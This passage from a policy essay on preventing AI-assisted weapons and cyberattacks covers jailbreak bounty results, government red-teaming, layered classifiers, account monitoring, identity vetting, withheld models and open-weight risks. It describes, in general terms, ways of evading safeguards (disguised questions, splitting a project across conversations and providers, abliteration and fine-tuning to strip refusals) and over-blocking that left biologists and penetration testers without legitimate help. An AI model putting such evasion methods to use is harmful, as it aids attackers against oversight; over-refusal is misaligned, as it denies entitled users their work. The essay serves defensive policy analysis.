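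A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer six or more of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000.

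The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in strength is less certain because attackers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage one before it, attackers would on average have found 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and about 48 per cent of the time they would have found one or none. The bounty may also understate what the best attackers can do. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

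Attackers who get past a model's safeguards may still get worse answers than an honest user. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but when they disguised the questions using the methods of two real jailbreaks, its accuracy fell to 49 and 32.3 per cent. An amateur would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. But the large difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

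### What government testers found

AISI's experts test safeguards by attacking models with the cooperation of leading AI companies. By December 2025, when the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to jailbreak leading models had risen sharply, at least for biological misuse, the best-defended subject. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to one model. With another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

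Seven hours is not much for a group prepared to spend years on a weapon, as Aum Shinrikyo was, but that is how long an unusually skilled expert took, and few terrorist groups have one. The ten-minute result may matter more to them, because it shows how little skill an attack takes once the method is public. How quickly developers repair safeguards is therefore about as important as how strong the safeguards are. Automation could also reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

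Protection also varied by subject. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) puts the time needed to get past safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers often build extra classifiers for one subject and rely on the model's refusals for the others. Biology may also be easier to defend than cybersecurity in some respects, since few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while security staff need to know how attackers break into networks.

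### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a request has to get past three layers, and that each stops 90 per cent of the attempts that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But an attacker can try again, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

For 1,000 attempts, this comes to about 63 per cent.

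Bans reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker about a 1 per cent chance of getting through, and 1,000 attempts take about 100 accounts. An attacker who can open only 20 accounts gets 200 attempts and an 18 per cent chance of getting through. To achieve the same result without bans, the company would have to make its three layers together five times as hard to get through. This is a good reason to make accounts harder to open.

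Layers that share a weakness protect much less. Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts use a disguise that none of the three layers recognises. Each layer could still stop 90 per cent of all attempts, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. But about 1.1 per cent of attempts would get through all three, about eleven times as many as if the layers failed independently. Someone who made 100 attempts would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once.

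Real classifiers share weaknesses, especially if a developer trains them on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored a set of jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of two separate classifiers resembled each other more than either resembled the probe's. Combining a classifier with the probe also worked better than combining the two classifiers, even though one of the two took far more compute to run than the probe. So a developer gains more from adding a layer that works differently than from adding another of the same kind.

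Attempts to jailbreak a model are not independent. Repeating a failed request 1,000 times achieves little, but a method that works once will often work again. An attacker may therefore fail for days and then get answers to a long series of questions until the company notices. For this reason, the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a more useful measure than the percentage of attempts a system blocks.

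### Monitoring accounts

Companies also look for misuse after the conversation is over. OpenAI says its safeguards include detection that runs separately from the live service, and disruption of the threats it finds. It also reports training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from people flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI describes this training in the model's system card, the document on abilities and safety tests that developers publish with a new model.

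A single flagged request is usually too weak a reason to ban a user. Suppose a company handles ten million requests, ten of them from terrorists, and its classifier flags one request in 2,000. Even if it catches all ten, 4,990 of the 5,000 flagged requests are innocent. Monitoring becomes useful when it combines flags from the same user, since an innocent user may trigger one by accident but seldom triggers 30 in a week on related subjects.

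A more careful attacker may never trigger an alarm. A large project consists of many tasks, and most of them, such as growing ordinary cells or writing a network program, are harmless on their own. A classifier that judges each exchange separately cannot detect a harmful project spread across many exchanges. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to consider several conversations together, which addresses this problem directly. The bounty tests provide little evidence of how well this works, because participants had to get answers to openly dangerous questions.

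Splitting up a project requires knowing its parts, which is much of what an amateur lacks, so the method suits a trained biologist better than a beginner. It also works better when the requests are spread across several companies, because none of them sees the whole project. Anthropic connected about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation case, but those accounts had sent millions of requests, while a terrorist group might need only a few hundred.

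### Identity checks and vetted researchers

Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, make it harder for someone to come back after a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues would apply strict safeguards to new anonymous accounts and relax them for customers whose identity and purpose the company has verified. A verified virologist could then get help that an anonymous user could not, and the company could withdraw that access if the virologist misused it.

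Developers have adopted much of this. OpenAI considers an institution's governance and safety arrangements before deciding whether to offer it a less restricted service through the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations that do biomedical research or security work can apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

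Anthropic has also begun to verify the identities of individual users. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that the checks will deter hackers and make it easier to connect a user's activities, but will also lead to complaints about privacy and disputes over whether appeals are fair. The checks have limits. When the American government told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreigners away from two of its models, the company had to cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to tell users' nationality in real time.

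Vetting an institution is harder to fool than checking a passport, but it can still fail. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and front companies, so it could have submitted a convincing application, though inspecting its laboratories or calling other scientists in the field might have raised doubts. Attackers can also take over the account of someone who has passed every check. A company that removes safeguards for a trusted customer should therefore keep monitoring the account.

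### Withholding a model

The strictest safeguard is not to sell the model to the public. Anthropic made this decision about Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI has a similar scheme for vetted defenders, called Daybreak.

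In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms: Mythos 5, for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, for everyone (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model answers it, so Fable did about as well as the weaker model in hacking tests. These classifiers were important because Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology.

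Three days after the launch, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. By Anthropic's account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code that showed how to exploit one of them. The company says it then tested other models, including much weaker ones, and found that they could do the same. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing that made Fable especially dangerous.

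Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is a sensible test, because a jailbreak matters to nonproliferation only if it provides something an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days. The 99 per cent figure does not measure how well Fable resists jailbreaks in general, since a known technique is much easier to block than a new one.

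The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks used in hacking. A jailbreak scores higher if it adds more to an attacker's abilities, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use and is easier to find. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had found no evidence of a critical (level 4) jailbreak, which does not rule out serious ones at level 3.

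Restricted release gives defenders a head start, but only until another developer offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that this will take a few months at most. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help defending themselves. They also object that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, whose failure will do more damage if people have trusted it and neglected other defences. This is a fair warning against relying on restricted release alone, but it gives little reason not to use the delay, provided that defenders spend it on repairs.

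### Who pays for the false alarms

The classifiers tested in late 2025 flagged one request in 2,000. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The figures are not directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests, but Anthropic had deliberately accepted many more false alarms with Fable 5. It set the classifiers to block anything that did not look clearly safe, so a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only something harmless.

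The safeguards affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and reduced these interruptions by about 85 per cent, mainly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. OpenAI also admits that its standard safeguards can cause some researchers a lot of difficulty.

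It is difficult for Anthropic to distinguish legitimate biological research from weapons work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A terrorist with some training can describe a project in the same terms, so information about the customer is more useful here than a better classifier. Vetted access is so important because it provides that information. A large university can probably get through the application, but a small laboratory in a poor country may find it much harder.

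Security staff have a similar problem. Fable's classifiers allow debugging, fixing known flaws and analyzing malicious software. They block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, because it looks just like an attack. According to the newsletter *The Day After Mythos*, a known security researcher could trigger the safeguards in June just by saying "Hi!", because the model's memory of earlier conversations contained security work. *The Day After Mythos* still considered the caution sensible, given what the model could do. The classifier that satisfied the government also flagged more harmless programming requests.

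These drawbacks affect safety as well as convenience. If the people who repair hospital networks get a weaker model while attackers use a jailbroken or stolen one, the safeguards help the attackers. But a researcher whom Fable turned away still got an answer from a model that had been among the most capable on sale a few weeks earlier. That disadvantage is tolerable for a few months, but it becomes much more serious if vetted access remains slow or limited to large institutions.

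### The least protected model

As with theft, the developer with the weakest protections matters more than the one with the strongest, because a terrorist can use any model capable enough for the purpose. If four companies' models each take an expert seven hours to jailbreak and a fifth takes ten minutes, an attacker needs only ten minutes. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

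The problem will not disappear as models improve, either. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks, and found that ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the differences in resistance. Resistance depended mainly on how much effort the developer had put into its defences. Computing cost is no longer a good excuse for neglecting them, since the probe-based system costs less than a twentieth as much to run as the classifiers it replaced. But a company still has to pay people to build its safeguards and try to break them, and false alarms drive customers away, so a less careful competitor has an advantage.

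### Mandatory testing and liability

Hendrycks and colleagues would use the law to remove that advantage. They want governments to test the safeguards of AI models, as regulators assess a nuclear reactor before it starts up. Government testers can see classified information about weapons, so they can judge better than a company whether an answer would help an attacker. AISI's work shows that such tests find weaknesses. It also suggests that testing once before release isn't enough, because attackers keep inventing new methods and developers keep changing their classifiers.

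Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have a financial reason to improve its safeguards without waiting for a regulator to tell it how. They do not propose licensing each model, because they think good practice changes too quickly and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

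Liability would probably work best on large companies with a lot to lose. It would do less to restrain a small developer that could go bankrupt, or a foreign one that a court could not reach. Investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used. And liability could lead to more false alarms, since a company would pay for a weapon its model helped to make but not for a medicine its classifier delayed.

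Neither proposal was US federal law by early December 2026. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and says it worked with officials on an executive order on AI security that President Trump issued on 2 June. The common industry standard it wants would be voluntary, though it also calls for strong regulation to follow. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most restrictions on releases, but consider voluntary testing of this kind a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require the state to test their safeguards.

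The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can also run its own evaluations, but developers do not need its approval before release. China requires developers to register public chatbots with the authorities before releasing them. The process includes tests of what the chatbots refuse, though these mostly cover political and other illegal content.

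The nearest European equivalent on liability is a revised directive on defective products, which covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. It falls short of the presumption that Hendrycks and colleagues want, because a victim still has to show that the product was defective. Courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. After a terrorist attack, the parties would probably dispute whether a model that an expert can jailbreak in seven hours is defective.

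## Open-weight models and the falling cost of a given capability

Safeguards on closed models achieve little if an attacker can download a comparable model for free. The three measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose also fail once a model's weights are published. Chip controls do not stop someone who needs only four accelerators to run the model. Information security cannot keep the weights secret after the developer has released them. Classifiers, monitoring and bans work only on computers the developer controls, and anyone who has the weights can train away the model's refusals. A quicker method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity behind the refusals and edits the weights to remove it.

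Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result of publishing a model with dangerous capabilities as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### A ban on publishing expert virologists

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree to ban publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. They do not object to open-weight models in general, and they think a technology should spread freely where it helps defenders more than attackers.

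The agreement would need a test. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, passed this threshold on the VCT, the best-known test of virology skill, by outscoring most expert virologists. Open models have probably caught up with o3 since. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI gives o3 147.3 and Kimi K2.5 148.2. The index does not measure virology, so Kimi K2.5 may be weaker than o3 in that subject. If it isn't, governments that adopted the threshold now would be banning something already public. They would need a higher threshold, such as the ability to guide a beginner through real laboratory work.

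Training compute would be a poor substitute for testing the model itself. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, and its estimates for the leading DeepSeek and Z.ai models of December 2025 are lower. All of these estimates fall below 10^25, the threshold the European Union's AI Act uses to presume systemic risk.

The Biological Weapons Convention is also a weak precedent, because it has no inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to know this. Their table of possible policies lists the convention under "low control", and they recommend the medium level, which corresponds to the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons. A ban on publishing models would in one way be easier to check than a ban on germ weapons, since anyone can download a published model and test it, but by then the breach could not be undone. A useful agreement would therefore have to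 make developers test their models before release and let someone else confirm the results.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent estimate of the gap is for hacking. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the index for hacking skill, was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

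Two governments tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older, and about as capable overall as one six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). UK AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months.

| Source | What it measured | Open models | Gap |
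|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability (ECI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking (Cyber ECI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is unclear. In UK AISI's tests, open models are catching up in hacking, where the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. These gaps also fluctuate because they depend on when developers happen to release strong models.

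A few months' difference matters a great deal now because Anthropic decided around March or April 2026, six or seven months before October, that Mythos was too good at hacking to sell to the public. The estimates are too rough to show whether a similar model is already free to download.

### What the evaluators found

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, shortly before its weights were due to become public. They used The Last Ones, a test they share in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

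On a harder test, in which a model must exploit known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in about 20 of them. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly defended organisation by itself if someone had already given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders watching it, so a real one might be harder to attack.

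More worryingly, Epoch AI has since found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix some time before the repaired browser reaches users. Attackers have always studied such fixes to find the underlying flaw, but this used to take a skilled person. Firefox is also the kind of frequently updated software that Hendrycks and colleagues consider relatively safe, compared with the neglected programs that run power stations.

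The evidence on biology is thinner. GLM-5.2 trailed closed American models by much less in science than in hacking. It scored 74.5 per cent on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, where three American models scored between 79 and 83. On the Chrome exploits it scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 38 to 57 for the American models. Olympiad problems are a poor test of laboratory skill, but these results suggest that scientific knowledge spreads to open models at least as fast as hacking skill does.

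CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than American models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to answer, not uplift.

The safeguards against hacking had a similar weakness. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, but it never refused to write a working exploit when the request stated no malicious purpose. UK AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more requests. CAISI tested the models with their refusals intact, so anyone who removed them would meet even less resistance.

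### Who would enforce a ban?

The Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a ban on publishing them would achieve little unless China enforced it. Washington could forbid American companies to publish or host such models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, and the government could presumably order the site to remove the file. People would then get it from a Chinese site or from one another. The United States has not imposed even these limits. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking frontier models for cyber risk, but it leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

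Beijing began to reconsider its own position in 2026. In July, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, said China might come to find such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, 2026). Later in July, President Xi called for both more open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the speech as a promise to keep publishing models, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

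On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of restricted exports that includes 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but the list would control the transfer of models abroad. This is the right distinction for nonproliferation because a company can monitor people who use a model on its website but not people who have downloaded it.

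So far, though, China has used the procedure to allow models to be released and licensed overseas. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for publishing models and licensing them overseas. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster assured companies that they could continue their commercial plans "as usual".

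If the draft becomes law, Beijing will be able to stop the publication of a dangerous model without an agreement with Washington. It is unclear whether it would use that power against a virology model. The draft's reported aims are national security and control over Chinese technology, and Chinese companies win foreign customers by publishing their models, but an epidemic would harm China too. If each government stopped its own companies from publishing dangerous models, the two countries would avoid the suspicion that has surrounded open models in the US–China talks, although neither could be sure that the other's tests were adequate.

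### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

A developer could also publish a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models did much worse on the removed subjects than models trained on the unfiltered data, and equally well on unrelated ones.

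The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker would. The filtered models resisted well through 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The difference makes sense because training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

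O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in the request. A trained biologist with the right papers could therefore get help understanding them. A beginner would do less well, because beginners don't know which papers matter.

The result may not carry over to the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 200 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a model that reasons well may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data without losing many customers, but a model that has learned to find and fix flaws in software has learned most of what it needs to exploit them.

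Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues, including Hendrycks, simulated attacks during training and rewarded the model for withstanding them. The resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat such safeguards, and that developers can easily overestimate how durable their own safeguards are.

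Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3. An agreement on releases could require this kind of test, because it measures what an attacker could do with the weights rather than how the model behaves as released. The results can still go out of date. If someone invents a better way to improve a published model, it could become more dangerous than the test showed, and the developer will no longer control it.

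UK AISI thinks no current method guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. Filtering training data may matter most to the proposed ban as a way for companies to comply. A company that filtered out virology could keep publishing models with other capabilities, which would make the agreement far easier for Beijing or American developers to accept.

### What people would lose

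Open weights are useful to many people who have nothing to do with weapons. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Users can adapt the model, and the developer cannot change or discontinue the copy they depend on. Safety researchers also need weights for experiments they cannot run through a website.

Open-weight models are also cheap. UK AISI compared the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. For a university or a company in a poor country, that difference may decide whether it uses a capable model at all.

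Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Security teams have reason to agree if a closed model's classifiers keep blocking their requests. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks the claim is overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods in a week.

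That disagreement is mostly about hacking. If published models lacked only expert virology, probably few people besides virologists would suffer, and virologists could apply for vetted access to a closed model. The narrow ban therefore looks much easier to defend than a general restriction on open weights.

### Toner's argument: two kinds of target

Helen Toner, who works at the Georgetown research centre CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that Hendrycks and colleagues have chosen the wrong goal. She agrees with them that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that one success could kill millions. But she disagrees that only a strict nonproliferation policy can prevent this.

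Her reason is that controlling the most advanced models differs from controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. The most advanced models at any given time need enormous clusters, so a government can find the few companies that build them. A fixed level of capability may be very expensive when a developer first reaches it, but it gets cheaper every year, and more and more people can afford it. Stopping terrorists requires controlling fixed capabilities, since smallpox remains dangerous after a better model comes out.

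Suppose that reaching some capability first costs $100 million, and that the cost of matching it falls threefold each year:

cost after t years = $100 million ÷ 3^t

After four years the cost is $100 million ÷ 81, or about $1.2 million. A university department or a rich individual could pay that, whereas only a few companies could pay the original $100 million.

The threefold rate is close to the best long-run measurement, which found that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.8-fold a year. At that pace, six halvings in four years would cut the $100 million cost to about $1.6 million. Cheaper chips would lower it further.

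That measurement ends in 2023, and Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest that developers have since become faster at reducing the computation needed to match an earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the ECI and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about an eleventh as many training calculations. DeepSeek's May 2025 R1 model matched Anthropic's three-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth as many.

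These pairs suggest that the cost of a capability may fall by nearly a factor of ten within months of the first success, for a company that knows how to reproduce it. They can't support a yearly rate, because Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative and each pair compares two companies that may work in different ways. Distillation could also account for part of the saving, since Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and DeepSeek of it.

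The hardware needed to run a model shrinks in the same way. Toner writes that tasks once requiring a world-class cluster will often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay at a year or less.

Toner illustrates the consequence with an imaginary history in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough field, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Horowitz and Kahn also reject the nuclear comparison, but Toner's argument is more directly relevant to terrorists.

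Her argument needs one qualification. Falling training costs at first help a terrorist cell only indirectly, by increasing the number of developers who could publish the model. The cell still lacks engineers and data, so costs must fall a very long way before they help it directly. A ban on publishing is harder to enforce on 500 companies in dozens of countries than on five, and it fails if even one of them publishes the model.

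### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative starts from the delay between closed and open models, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. During that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and Toner mentions uplift trials as a way to get them. Limited delays to open releases would also lengthen it, by postponing its end. If researchers foresaw a capability six months before it reached the frontier, and open models matched it six months afterwards, the buffer would last a year. Delaying open releases by another year would extend it to two years.

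She suggests how governments might use the time, though she admits that she is not an expert in either field. They could prepare for hacking by helping the operators of power and water systems rework their security, and by planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could also pay for defensive tools built with the newest models, so that ordinary software includes these tools before attackers get the same abilities. They could prepare for disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, storing masks and other protective equipment, and looking for outbreaks more widely. They could also invest in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and in factories that can make them quickly.

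Much of this does not involve AI, which separates her proposal from the hope that good AI will simply beat bad AI. She thinks a newer model can partly defend against an older one, but somebody has to install the defence.

In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If open models have since matched o3 in virology as well as in general ability, much of that buffer has gone. There has been little progress in the area she lists first. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a version without safeguards got most of its dangerous orders past DNA screening software, which suggests that one of the cheapest defences on her list still needs work.

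### Kapoor and Narayanan: the cost of relying on denial

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They warn against relying on a single chokepoint that provides only months of delay, and add that one discovery that made training much cheaper could make it ineffective.

Their other objection is political. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, they do not find chip export controls very troubling, and they would accept voluntary testing before release. But they think a government determined to keep a capability from spreading would have to go much further, restricting open weights, then access to capable closed models,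 and perhaps licensing each release. They ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from encryption. In the 1990s the American government classed encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, investigated a programmer who had released some, and proposed a back door so that it could read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that history also offers a counterexample, since terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept wider powers for the FBI.

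The encryption case is a better warning against restricting hacking tools than against restricting information about pathogens. Encryption mainly protects its users, and restricting it was a mistake because the public needed it more than criminals did. One could argue the same for a model that finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to argue for instructions for making a biological virus.

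Resilience, in their account, means spreading defences across many places so that no single failure is fatal. They want security experts with AI tools to test schools, hospitals and power grids as thoroughly as technology companies test their own products, and they would pay people to report flaws in those systems. In biology, they also want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps before anyone else does.

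They concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American federal government has been bad at all of these. It has not even passed the measures that most sides in the AI debate support. Controls on a few companies are tempting because a president can impose them alone. This is a good explanation of why resilience has lagged, but it is also a reason not to rely on resilience.

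### Where they still disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. This contradicts Toner, who reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely and says they make this very explicit. Two of the resilience measures they mention, protective equipment and sturdier infrastructure, are also on her list. Toner calls it valuable that open equivalents now arrive months or years after closed models, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen the delay.

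Her reading is still easy to understand. The remarks on resilience take up a few lines at the end of a long chapter on denial. Hendrycks and colleagues give no date or condition for lifting the controls, and some of their measures, such as security features that arrive as new chips replace old ones, would take years to have much effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan's chokepoint objection needs a similar correction, although it is right about open weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose many overlapping measures because they expect each to fail sometimes. Those measures back one another up against thieves and smugglers, but they all fail together if a developer decides to publish the weights, leaving only the proposed ban.

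The fear of ever wider state power is also partly right. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose nationalising AI companies and licensing models. But a ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would require someone to approve a model before its developer publishes it, which is effectively licensing. As training gets cheaper, the rule would have to cover smaller and smaller developers. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, one that costs $100 million today will cost about $12.8 million in two years. A government could limit the expansion of its power by restricting the rule to biology and making it lapse unless the legislature renews it.

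The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the defences take longer than the buffer lasts. Six months is enough time for an operator to patch a known flaw or for a government to buy masks, but replacing the control software of a power grid takes years, and so does developing a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably keep withholding the capability for as long as they could. Toner would put the effort into the defences even if they were going to be late. She admits that attacks could do enormous damage if AI advances very fast or the adaptations prove too hard, and she doesn't claim to have an answer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments that fail to invest in resilience will end up imposing harsh controls anyway, and that the controls won't work well.

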